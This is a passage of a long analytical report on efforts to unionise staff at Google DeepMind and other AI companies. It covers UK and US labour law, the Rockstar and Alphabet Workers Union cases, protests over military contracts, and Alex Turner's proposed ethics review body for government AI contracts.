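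The most serious allegation against Google comes from a former DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin, a UTAW member who is suing for unfair dismissal. The researcher says Google dismissed them for protesting against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes this, according to tportal. Because the allegation concerns a protest, a win for the researcher would not prove that Google punishes people for union organising. The case could still discourage colleagues from joining the union, because the protest was about one of its campaign's main causes.

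The unions' conduct is also open to criticism. The CWU and the staff have presented the campaign mainly as a way to end military contracts, but the unions' formal request does not mention those contracts. An employee who votes for recognition because of Gaza could end up with annual salary talks. Since May, the organisers have been frank about their aims but much less frank about how little the law would help achieve them.

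### Staff who oppose the union

Hewett said that DeepMind had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". He did not say how many employees were opposed or why, and an employer has an interest in stressing disagreement among its staff. But some opposition is almost certain in a workforce of this size, especially from the colleagues Sofia Liguori described who accept the case for defence work.

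Engineers who are proud of Google's defence work have a reasonable objection to this particular campaign. In May, Chadfield urged Google to "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts". These engineers would not have to join the CWU, but if it won recognition, it would negotiate their pay while campaigning against their projects.

Other doubts concern union membership itself rather than war. According to the Google-wide campaign's list of common questions, staff asked Unite and the CWU whether everyone in a role would get the same pay, whether the unions would expect them to strike and lose money, how the unions were connected to political parties, and whether they could still take concerns directly to their managers. These questions matter most to people who already negotiate well for themselves, and DeepMind employs many of them.

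Some staff may also prefer the representation they already have. According to UA.News, Google says it engages with internal groups of employee representatives, and the campaign's questions mention an existing "Googler Forum". The unions reply that only a union can give staff an independent voice. A forum that relies on the employer's goodwill has the same weakness as the 2018 pledge.

### The Rockstar Games ballot

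On November 12, the day the unions applied to the CAC over DeepMind, UK staff at Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, began voting on whether the company should recognise the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain (IWGB). Pooran reports in *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal* that management and the union had agreed to hold the ballot after four months of meetings.

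The union lost the recognition vote, which closed on November 26, by 1,163 votes to 381, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. Turnout was 93.2%, and 75.3% of voters opposed recognition.

The result shows that a vote among union members can be a poor guide to what their colleagues think. The IWGB had enough active supporters at Rockstar to run a campaign and reach an agreement with management, and it would presumably have won a vote limited to its own members. But when nearly everyone voted, three in four voted no. The 98% vote at DeepMind included only people who had chosen to join the CWU.

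The result of a ballot would also depend on how many opponents vote. The organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted more than half of the 1,200 staff to vote, and most of those to vote yes. If turnout were just over half, 301 yes votes, or about 25% of the unit, could meet that goal. At Rockstar, the IWGB won almost as large a share, with 381 yes votes from about 23% of those entitled to vote, but it lost by a wide margin because its opponents voted too.

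But Rockstar is not a close match for DeepMind. Its staff work at offices in five cities, while the DeepMind bid covers London. The ballot also overlapped with the release of Grand Theft Auto VI, which took $3.79 billion in pre-orders and first-day sales, so staff may have felt unusually positive about the company.

The campaigns were also about different things. Recognition at Rockstar would have covered pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, and given staff a right to be consulted on layoffs and the use of AI, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's staff turned down a wider agenda than the CAC could impose at DeepMind. DeepMind's organisers hope to attract people who care more about military use of AI than about pay, but this focus could drive away colleagues who disagree with them or want a union to keep to workplace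 matters.

Relations with management also differed, though which union this helped is unclear. Rockstar's head of publishing, Jennifer Kolbe, had said if staff wanted a union, "they will have a union", whereas Google refused voluntary recognition. But Rockstar had also fired 31 IWGB members in October 2025. The union called this union busting, and 23 former employees have taken the company to an employment tribunal, which has not yet ruled. Rockstar says it dismissed them over "disparaging" comments on the chat service Discord. The firings may have frightened some potential supporters and angered others. DeepMind has made no layoffs in years, so its staff may feel safer voting for a union but also have less reason to think they need one.

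## Organising under United States labour law

The recognition bid at DeepMind covers only staff in London. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google itself are based in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs unions in private companies. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces the Act. No union is known to have used it to win bargaining rights for researchers at a frontier lab.

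### How a union is certified

A union first asks employees to sign cards saying that they want it to represent them. Once 30% of a proposed bargaining unit have signed, it can petition the NLRB for an election. Organisers usually wait until well over half have signed, because some supporters change their minds when the employer starts campaigning.

A regional director of the agency then decides whether the unit is appropriate, which mostly depends on how much the employees have in common in their duties, pay and supervision. The employer must give the union the voters' names and contact details, which a British union does not get. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast. A union that loses must wait a year for another election in the same unit, compared with three years in Britain.

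The election process can be quick. A union petitioned on May 28, 2026 to represent 21 Microsoft workers in Franklin Park, Illinois, and won by 12 votes to 8 in a count issued 27 days later, according to the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation* (2026). Britain's standard timetable for a contested case is about five months.

According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, after a union is certified the employer must bargain in good faith and sign any agreement the two sides reach. The Act does not require either side to accept a proposal.

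Delays tend to come after the vote, because an employer can't appeal the result directly. An employer that thinks the NLRB made a mistake has to refuse to bargain, wait for the NLRB to rule that the refusal was illegal, and then challenge that ruling in a federal appeals court.

### Why senior researchers may not count

The Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with the authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, reward or assign other employees, or to direct them "responsibly", as long as the role requires independent judgement. Any one of these powers is enough. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor, since a product manager may supervise nobody.

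At a lab, it would be hardest to decide whether senior researchers who lead projects without formally managing anyone are supervisors. In NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care (2001), the Supreme Court held that nurses who directed less skilled staff could be supervisors even though they used ordinary professional judgement. The NLRB later limited the effect of that ruling. Directing others now counts as supervision only if the employer holds the person accountable for their performance of the work. A scientist who suggests experiments to colleagues would therefore usually be able to vote in a union election, but one whose bonus depends on the team's results might not.

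The law also excludes managers, meaning people who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In 1980 the Supreme Court put Yeshiva University's professors in this category because they effectively controlled its courses and academic standards. A lab could make the same argument about researchers who decide which models to train.

Supervisors and managers can't vote in union elections, and the Act gives them almost no protection if the company punishes them for protesting. It probably doesn't cover the more than 20 directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai. Alex Turner built his campaign at DeepMind around people the company could not easily replace. In the United States, many such people would have to rely on their value to the company instead of on labour law.

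### What an employer must bargain over

An American employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The last part covers matters such as discipline, work assignments, safety and layoffs, so the list is longer than the one Britain's Central Arbitration Committee can impose, which is limited to pay, hours and holidays. Either side may raise other lawful subjects, but the other side can decline to discuss them, and neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on them.

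In First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on those employees, but not over its decision to drop the customer. The court also thought that choices about "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly.

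Selling an existing model to the Pentagon affects employees' jobs less than that, so a lab could almost certainly refuse to bargain over the decision. No ruling has yet applied these rules to an AI lab's military contracts.

| Union proposal | Must the employer bargain? |
|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and hours | Yes |
| Layoff procedures and severance pay | Yes |
| Protection from discipline for declining military work | Probably, because it concerns assignments and discipline |
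| Transfers or security clearances needed for a military contract | Probably, as effects of the contract on staff |
| An ethics body with power over contracts | Probably not |
| Refusing a military customer | No |

### The Alphabet Workers Union

A minority union organises and campaigns without being recognised as the representative of a majority of workers, so the employer has no duty to bargain with it. The Alphabet Workers Union, which launched in January 2021, is the best-known example in the technology industry. The Communications Workers of America, a large national union, helped set it up. It had about 250 members at first, in a company of more than 120,000 people, according to The New Republic's *Can a Union Make Google Less Evil?*

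The Alphabet Workers Union's founders complained about AI work for the Department of Defense and the treatment of temporary staff. They could raise both issues together because a minority union doesn't need a government agency to approve its unit or its demands. It can also admit contractors, whom Google does not regard as its employees. Several founders told The New Republic that going public early made them feel safer. Alex Gorowara, a software engineer, said they could not have kept the union quiet indefinitely.

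By early 2026 the union had roughly 1,400 members in North America, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. That is less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce, even counting members who work for contractors.

The union can reach far more people with a petition. In July 2026 members took one with more than 4,500 signatures to Google's headquarters, asking for better severance pay, stronger job protection, and voluntary departures before any compulsory layoffs. Kaylee Lubick, a senior software engineer, said the senior vice presidents' offices were dark and locked, and that a spokesperson was waiting at Sundar Pichai's office (KALW, *Google workers are demanding job security protections*, 2026). Google said it respected people's right to voice their opinions and gather safely.

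The petition had several times as many signatures as the April letter against classified military work. The comparison is rough because the April letter's organisers had much less time to collect signatures, but job security probably matters to more of Google's staff than military contracts do.

The union says its campaign led to exit packages for 70,000 employees (TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026)). Google had its own reasons to prefer voluntary departures, so it is hard to judge how much the campaign contributed.

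The Alphabet Workers Union played a clearer part in changing what Google staff could say about the government's antitrust case. In August 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, emailed all staff telling them to "refrain from commenting" on the case, inside or outside Google. The union filed a charge with the NLRB, which it could do without a majority because anyone can file one. In April 2025 the union announced an agreement that protects employees' right to discuss the case (Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Victory Against Google’s Antitrust Gag Order* (2025)).

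Some of its members are contractors who rate the output of Google's search engine and AI models. After a union campaign, raters at the supplier RaterLabs got a raise in early 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to around $14. But a year later, Google ended its contract with RaterLabs' parent company, Appen. TechSpot reports that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI lost their jobs in 2025.

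### Who bargains with Google's contractors

Contractors can form a majority union at the company that employs them, but that company may be unable to raise pay much if Google sets the budget. The Alphabet Workers Union has therefore asked the NLRB to treat Google as a joint employer, a company that shares enough control over the workers' conditions that it must also bargain with their union.

The Alphabet Workers Union persuaded the NLRB that Google was a joint employer of a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on YouTube Music for the outsourcing company Cognizant. The team voted 41 to 0 to join the union in April 2023. The NLRB upheld the result in July, and Google refused to bargain in order to get the case before a court (Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* (2024)).

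According to the law firm Proskauer, the workers lost their jobs when Google's contract with Cognizant expired in February 2024. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that there was nothing left to decide. It cancelled both the order to bargain and the finding that Google was a joint employer (Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025)), so the union could not use that finding in later cases.

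The second dispute concerns writers and designers at Accenture Flex, a staffing subsidiary of the consultancy Accenture, who work remotely on Google's help pages. They voted 26 to 2 for the union in a November 2023 count. A year later the NLRB ruled by two votes to one that Google was their joint employer (Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024)). In December 2024 the team became the first workers represented by the union to get a contract, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. They are now negotiating a second contract with Accenture and want Google to take part.

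Google said it did not object to the workers forming a union but that it did not control their terms of employment. It told the NLRB that it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture Flex in July 2024. On April 8, 2026, the NLRB rejected this defence because Google had not raised the change while the original case was still open (*Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC*, 2026). The board ordered the company to bargain and to post a notice to employees for 60 days.

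The order includes no compensation for the workers. One of the three members, David Prouty, wanted Google to pay for any measurable loss its refusal had caused, but the other two followed a 1970 precedent against this. An employer that refuses to bargain while it waits for a court therefore risks little beyond legal fees.

Google and the union challenged the decision in different appeals courts, and on April 23 a lottery sent the case to the Ninth Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) called this a blow to Google because that court has largely sided with the NLRB. No ruling is publicly known. If Google's contract with Accenture ends before the court rules, this case could also become moot.

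Winning would not settle what Google had to bargain about. In a recycling plant case decided the same week, the NLRB said that whether a joint employer must bargain is a separate question from what it must bargain about, according to the agency's weekly summary (NLRB, 2026).

### When the law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees whether or not they have a union. It forbids employers to punish protected concerted activity, which is joint action by workers over their working conditions. In the 2018 Google walkout, 20,000 employees protested against secret payouts to executives accused of sexual harassment. This is a clear example of protected activity because harassment at work is a working condition. Google later stopped requiring employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

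Whether the Act protects a protest about a customer is much less certain. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees could campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, such as the minimum wage, but that at some point the connection with their interests as employees becomes too weak for the Act to protect them. OnLabor, a labour law blog, doubted that the Act protects technology workers who organise for moral aims, because those aims do not concern their material interests as employees.

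The best counterargument is that engineers are objecting to the work their employer assigns them. This argument works for an engineer assigned to a weapons project, but it is harder to make for someone whose only connection to the Pentagon is that it also buys Gemini.

A case against Google nearly tested this question. In 2019 the company dismissed several employees who had campaigned against its work with US border and immigration agencies. NLRB prosecutors accused it of firing some of them for protesting against its relationship with Customs and Border Protection, and a judge heard weeks of testimony in 2021 (Fortune (2021)). Google denied wrongdoing. The hearings stopped during a dispute over whether the NLRB could make Walker testify. In March 2022 Google settled with the six remaining current and former employees (Reuters (2022)), so the judge did not rule on whether the protest was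 protected.

Employees cannot take a case under the Act to court themselves. They file a charge with the NLRB, and its general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides whether to prosecute, so it matters who holds that office. In 2021 the agency's lawyers were willing to argue that a protest about a government customer was protected. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, takes a narrower view.

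The National Labor Relations Board has also been reluctant to protect employees' objections to what their employer produces. In April 2026 it ruled that the Korean Resource Center, in Los Angeles, lawfully dismissed an employee after the employee complained to an outside group that a planned mural was racially offensive. The Board accepted that the complaint grew out of earlier joint action by staff, but held that it was not for "mutual aid and protection".

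Legal protection also depends on how employees protest. In NLRB v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp. (1939), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could dismiss strikers who had seized its factory, even though the company had itself broken labour law. A short, peaceful stoppage on the premises can still be protected. The NLRB looks at how long it lasted, whether it kept others from working, and whether the employer gave the employees a chance to air their grievances before ordering them out. In September 2026 the agency's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

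### The Nimbus sit-ins

In April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale, California, on the same day, demanding that the company drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Four people in New York refused to leave and were arrested, according to Legal Newsline.

Google confirmed within days that it had fired 28 people. The employees later complained to the NLRB that about 50 had been fired or put on leave (AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*). The organisers, writing in The Nation (2024), counted 30 dismissals the day after the protests and 20 more the following Monday. They said some of those dismissed were bystanders, while Google said all of them had been "directly involved in disruptive activity".

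That disagreement could affect individual cases, because Google's argument about disruption would not apply to someone who had only watched. But a person dismissed for supporting the protest would still have to show that it was at least partly about working conditions.

The NLRB's docket *Google, LLC* (2024), which matches the complaint by date and allegation, showed no action on the charge in the year after it was filed. HR Dive reported that the charge was still open in September 2025, and there has been no public sign of a ruling or settlement since. Carey's office would have to decide whether to prosecute it, so its prospects look poor.

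Some of the dismissed employees have made more progress under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans retaliation against employees who oppose discrimination by their employer and lets them sue. The protesters had also accused Google of discriminating against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Google asked a federal court to dismiss the case, Anderson v. Google, arguing that a disruptive occupation was not a reasonable way to oppose discrimination. In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the Title VII claims proceed because deciding what was reasonable required more facts, but she dismissed some of the state and local claims.

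The decision only allows the employees to try to prove their case. A win would rest on what they said about discrimination, so it would not establish a right to protest against a military contract.

### Microsoft's dismissals

Microsoft staff have run a similar campaign, and one of their cases produced the clearest recent statement of the NLRB's position. In May 2024, employees petitioned Microsoft to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Months later, two employees organised a demonstration at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, that included a walkout, a vigil, speakers and a fundraiser. Security staff told them to move to public land nearby, and Microsoft dismissed both when they did not move.

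On July 10, 2026, lawyers in Carey's office concluded that the protest "was not protected activity" and that the dismissals were lawful (the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026)). The invitation to the event linked indirectly to the petition, and one of the petition's demands concerned employees' safety and freedom to speak at work. The lawyers thought this link too weak to make working conditions an aim of the protest itself. They also rejected an argument that ties with Israel could hurt Microsoft's finances and eventually its employees' pay, according to the National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a “Workplace” Protest?*

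The memo is legal advice to a regional office and does not bind the NLRB's members or the courts, but it determines what happens to charges like this one while Carey is in office. Redmond (2026), a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, took it to mean that employees have no blanket protection for protests about social causes unrelated to work.

Under current precedent, a protest is protected if one of its aims is to improve working conditions, even if other aims matter more to the participants. Staff who oppose a military contract could therefore strengthen their position by including a real workplace demand, such as protection from being assigned to the project. The precedent is a 2024 decision about a Home Depot employee who wore a Black Lives Matter message on an apron. Carey disagrees with it and plans to ask the agency's members to overturn it, so this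 approach may not work for long.

Microsoft dismissed more protesters in 2025, including employees who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, that August. In September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith attributed the decision to a review that followed a Guardian report that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protests had kept attention on the subject, but the Guardian's evidence of a specific use seems to have mattered more.

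Microsoft could also cite its own terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. Under Nimbus, specially adjusted terms replace Google's standard ones, so Google might have less power to act even if its staff found similar evidence.

### Organising at other companies in 2026

The Franklin Park election at Microsoft is the only documented union election of the year at these companies. The winner, Local 399 of the International Union of Operating Engineers, mainly represents people who run heating, cooling and other building equipment, so the voters were probably not AI developers. Microsoft has been fairly open to unions among its video game staff. In 2022 it signed an agreement with the Communications Workers of America to stay neutral when employees of the game publisher Activision Blizzard organised. But it has not tolerated protests on its premises about Israel.

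The documented effort at Meta is in Britain, where employees began signing up with United Tech and Allied Workers, the union branch that also organises at DeepMind. One employee told Tech Policy Press that they needed only 500 people to win recognition. That is 10% of Meta's roughly 5,000 British staff, which is enough to apply to the Central Arbitration Committee but not to win a ballot. The same employee said the group had a good number of sign-ups after a few weeks and hoped to grow from hundreds of members to thousands.

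Some American staff organise outside unions. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, joined the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of technology employees, after Israel's 2023 campaign in Gaza. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving white-collar staff in Silicon Valley new reasons to unionise.

No union, election petition or recognition request is publicly documented at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2026. Organisers could be working in secret, as the founders of the Alphabet Workers Union did before 2021.

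## The demand for independent ethics oversight

DeepMind's London organisers want Google to create an independent ethics oversight body, a group with defined powers to review the company's projects or contracts against stated ethical limits. The CWU mentioned the demand in half a sentence of its May statement and did not describe how the body would work.

An independent ethics body's power depends on who appoints its members, which documents they see, whether they can block a contract or only advise on it, what they publish and who can dissolve the body. It also depends on whether anyone can check what a customer does with a model after delivery. A veto achieves little if nobody shows the members the contracts. Even without one, they can have some influence if managers would be embarrassed to overrule their advice.

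### Google's earlier oversight bodies

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it, and no decision by the board is publicly known. The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders could not tell whether it gave any advice or whether Google followed it.

DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence. They proposed the kind of structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they expected theirs to become. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations with Google were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said that DeepMind's research and its uses would be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of senior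 executives from Google, which stood to profit from the work.

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, without relying on anybody's good intentions. He later worked to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a say when a safety question came up. Turner thinks the Pentagon contract shows how little influence this gave him, though he concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

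Google tried a more open approach in March 2019, when it announced an advisory council of eight outside experts. Google chose the members itself and planned for them to meet four times that year to discuss difficult uses of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

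Staff pressure ended Google's oversight council, although the petition had asked only for one member's removal. The petitioners could fairly complain that nobody had consulted them about the appointments. But a council that reviews military work also needs members whom supporters of that work trust, and other employees may find some of those members' views offensive. Staff who want a lasting council would have to accept some appointments they dislike.

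Google now relies on internal reviews. Google (2026) describes a forum at DeepMind that approves new models before release, separate reviews for applications, and monitoring for misuse of consumer products. Deciding whether a model is fit for release is different from deciding whether a particular army should have it, and monitoring consumer products doesn't show how a model is used on an isolated military network.

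### Turner's two standards

The most detailed design from DeepMind's staff is Alex Turner's 25-page proposal, which Google never adopted. He has since published a version that any AI company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets two limits, which Turner calls standards, and creates a review body to judge contracts against them.

Standard 1 bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. Google's Pentagon contract reportedly uses similar words, but Turner defines the term. An identifiable person, legally accountable for the decision, must form an independent judgement about the target and the risk to noncombatants. Turner wanted to rule out nominal approval, so a system fails if it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to weigh, even if an officer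 approves every one. But he sets no minimum time per decision, so the reviewers would have to judge each case, which they could do only if the military told them how its officers worked.

The standard exempts defences against incoming weapons, as well as research on autonomous systems, provided nobody deploys those systems against real targets. A company could therefore help develop much of an autonomous weapon without breaching the standard.

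Standard 2 forbids using bulk data to build profiles or risk scores of people who aren't already under individual investigation. It covers data that an agency buys from commercial brokers, which closes a common way around surveillance law. An agency needs legal process from a federal judge to analyze anyone on US soil, or an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere.

People elsewhere get less protection. In a war zone, an authorised military operation could use AI to pick out previously unknown people from bulk data, though any attack on them would still have to meet Standard 1. Turner writes that the moral case against such profiling doesn't depend on nationality, and attributes the weaker protection to political and legal realities.

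The framework would also do less about Israel than many of DeepMind's organisers want. The published version covers foreign armed forces but leaves out ordinary cloud storage and computing, which are a large part of Project Nimbus. The version Turner showed to senior Google employees covered only governments in the Fourteen Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that does not include Israel.

### The seven-person review body

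Google's chief scientist would appoint the seven members after consulting other executives. At least four would come from AI research or development, and one from another field such as the law of war or ethics. The remaining two would come from teams that sell or deploy AI to the public sector, which at Google means the cloud division. Turner gave the division those seats to reduce its opposition and to bring in people who understand defence contracts. They would have to stand aside only when their own team or reporting line had handled the deal. They could therefore still vote on a close colleague's contract, though the other five members could outvote them.

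The members would have at least a fifth of their working time for the task and at least four full-time staff to help them. Managers could not hold members' findings against them in decisions about pay or promotion. These rules guard against members being too busy or too nervous to do the work. The members would still be employees, and most would presumably own Google shares, so this is not the independent body the union has asked for.

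Contracts that might breach either standard would need review before signing. The reviewers would have ten business days to object, and could take ten more by issuing a written hold. If they did neither in time, the contract could go ahead. The limit addresses the sales team's likely complaint about delay, but it also means that an overworked body would approve contracts by default. Its members could partly protect themselves, because the ten days would begin only when they confirmed that the paperwork was complete, and they would decide what counts as complete. A sales team would see that as a way to stall.

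Contracts for work such as translation and logistics could start immediately, with a check within 15 business days. One of the AI researchers on the body would decide which contracts needed the full review, so the sales team could not avoid scrutiny by describing a targeting system as logistics.

### Advice that management can override

The review body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract breached a standard, the chief scientist or the chief executive could proceed anyway, but would have to give the body a written explanation. If a majority of members still disagreed, a yearly report to the company's AI staff would record the override. The report would give the number of overrides and the rank of the executive responsible, but not the reasoning or the contract's details.

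Turner's design relies on embarrassment to stop executives from ignoring advice while letting everyone assume they followed it. But an override in January might not be reported until December, long after the company had signed a contract. Staff would then learn how many times management had overruled the body, but not on what. That might not much embarrass a chief executive who had already signed one over the objections of hundreds of employees.

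The text is also unclear about timing. One passage delays the contract until an executive has explained the override in writing, while another allows the explanation up to 30 days after the decision to proceed. A company could use the looser wording to sign the contract before explaining the override.

Any employee assigned to a government project could ask the oversight body whether the project complied, and the body would have to answer within ten business days. If executives had overridden a finding against the project, the company could not make the employee keep working on it as a condition of employment.

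If at least six of the seven members held to their objection, or five in a case about the use of force, they could take it to a committee of the company's board. Turner included this provision partly so that he could give it up in negotiations. Without it, the chief executive would make the final decision.

Turner cites Al Shimari v. CACI to give executives a selfish reason to accept all this. In 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict in that case against a defence contractor over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. No court has held an AI supplier liable in the same way, but a record of careful review could help a supplier defend itself. A company lawyer would attend the body's discussions, which Turner says would prevent plaintiffs from obtaining the records.

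He is too confident about this. American courts protect discussions held to obtain legal advice, and a lawyer's presence alone does not make a discussion protected. A company that discloses the helpful parts of a protected record may also have to hand over the rest. Another drawback is that the secrecy keeps the findings from the employees whose opinion is supposed to restrain management.

The company would need the review body's approval to remove or weaken the systems that monitor use and let it suspend a customer, but the body would have no other veto. Google's reported contract instead requires it to help adjust its filters on request.

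### How the body could end

Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons without warning staff, and Turner wanted to make it harder to do something similar again. Management would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice before dissolving the review body, and disclose any unresolved findings. The same rule would apply to less obvious ways of weakening the body, such as cutting its budget, leaving seats empty or moving AI work outside its remit.

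Reorganisation is a realistic threat. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that deals with governments. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team would lose access and independence. Turner's rules would at least have required a month's notice of a change that took work away from the review body, but notice only gives staff time to protest. The framework is a company policy, so employees could not enforce it in court unless Google also wrote it into their contracts or a binding agreement.

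The weakest point in the design is the chief scientist, who could remove any member by giving the others a written explanation. Turner was counting on Jeff Dean, who announced his departure less than five months after Turner showed him the proposal. Under Turner's plan for such a departure, Dean's powers would have passed to the body's chair, whom Dean would have chosen. But Google also made Hassabis chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The framework does not settle whether somebody with a new but similar title could claim those powers from the chair, and management could have exploited that gap.

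### Checking use on classified networks

Opponents of Google's classified work argue that no review body can inspect work it can't see. Turner accepts this for air-gapped networks and proposes keeping risky uses off them. Any work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run on the company's own cloud, or on a customer's machines with a permanent connection to the company. The company could then monitor use and suspend the service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation.

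Isolated networks would get only narrow models, for jobs such as translation or predicting when equipment needs repair. Researchers would first remove abilities that could be used for targeting or surveillance. They can't guarantee that nobody will restore those abilities, so Turner asks only that they make it not worth doing. Licences would expire after 12 months.

Two or three members of the review body would hold top-secret clearance. They would read the classified papers and give their colleagues an unclassified summary, and a majority could ask another cleared person for a second opinion. Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify these summaries because they are the company's own judgements. Officials might well disagree, since even a short explanation of why a system fails could reveal how it works. Turner expects such disputes and promises members an outside lawyer.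 The government also decides who gets a clearance, so it could deprive the body of the only members able to read the papers.

These rules would have prevented Google from putting a general-purpose Gemini model on an air-gapped Pentagon network. They are a coherent answer to the inspection problem, but the Pentagon would probably have refused them. It had just punished Anthropic for insisting on far fewer limits, and it could buy from companies that asked for no such rules.

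### The drone-swarm contest

Google's existing review process sometimes stops a project. In February 2026, Google left a Pentagon contest for drone swarms that a commander could direct by voice, even though its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the withdrawal came after an internal ethics review.

Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of resources. A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints a longer version of the Bloomberg article, adds that several Google employees involved were disappointed, which suggests that the team wanted to continue. The review was probably a cause of the withdrawal,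 but the published records establish only that it came before the withdrawal. Nobody outside Google knows who conducted the review or what standard they applied.

The reviewers had a clear military purpose to assess, because later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for work covering "launch to termination". The contract Google signed in April allows any lawful purpose and names none in particular. Reviewers can't weigh the harm of a use that nobody has described, so access to the customer's plans may matter more than a veto. Turner's framework would require the Pentagon to share the legal analysis behind its intended uses, but his exemption for research might have allowed the drone contest.

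Anthropic also entered the contest, though the Pentagon did not select it. The company had judged its proposal consistent with its limits on fully autonomous weapons. Two companies known for their caution therefore reviewed entries to the same contest and reached different decisions. The proposals may have differed, but internal review depends heavily on who conducts it and how the company has worded its limits.

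### Who should decide defence policy

The Pentagon's main objection to limits set by suppliers is that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how the armed forces operate. Aircraft manufacturers don't choose which missions their planes fly. The objection is even stronger against an oversight body that answers to DeepMind's staff in London, many of whom cannot vote in American elections.

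Platformer replies that no federal statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance, so permitting "all lawful use" permits almost anything. This is somewhat overstated, because the law of armed conflict still applies and the Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons, though it can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

A simpler reply is that a company that refuses to sell something is not making policy, because the government can buy from another company or pass a law. This argument works well for a decision made before a contract begins, but less well for Turner's power to suspend a service during a military operation. A supplier able to do that has some control over the operation, whatever its motives. Turner leaves the decision to the chief scientist and the chief executive, and lets them restrict particular features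 if a full suspension would endanger people.

Turner also says that his standards should give way once Congress acts, but five of the seven members and the chief scientist would first have to agree that the new law was at least as protective. If Congress deliberately chose a looser rule, the company would keep its own. That position is defensible for a private seller, but it does not defer to elected government, and supporters of the framework should not claim that it does.

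### Who pays for oversight

An oversight body may hesitate to criticise the company that funds it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, has tried to reduce this problem by taking its funding through a trust. Meta is still the trust's only contributor, and Just Security calls that dependence a vulnerability.

Turner's budget rule is weaker than a trust because the company could still cut the money after giving notice. His better safeguard is a neutral auditor, chosen jointly by the company and the government, who would verify that the customer was complying. This auditor would be less dependent on Google, but the Pentagon could reject anyone it thought too strict.

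Outside members would help make an oversight body independent, but they would not be enough. The experts on the 2019 council did not work for Google, and Google still dismissed them all within days. A union could offer a different protection by negotiating the body's budget, membership and access to contracts, so that management would break an agreement if it changed them alone. Google would first have to agree to bargain over those subjects.

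## The demand for a right to refuse projects

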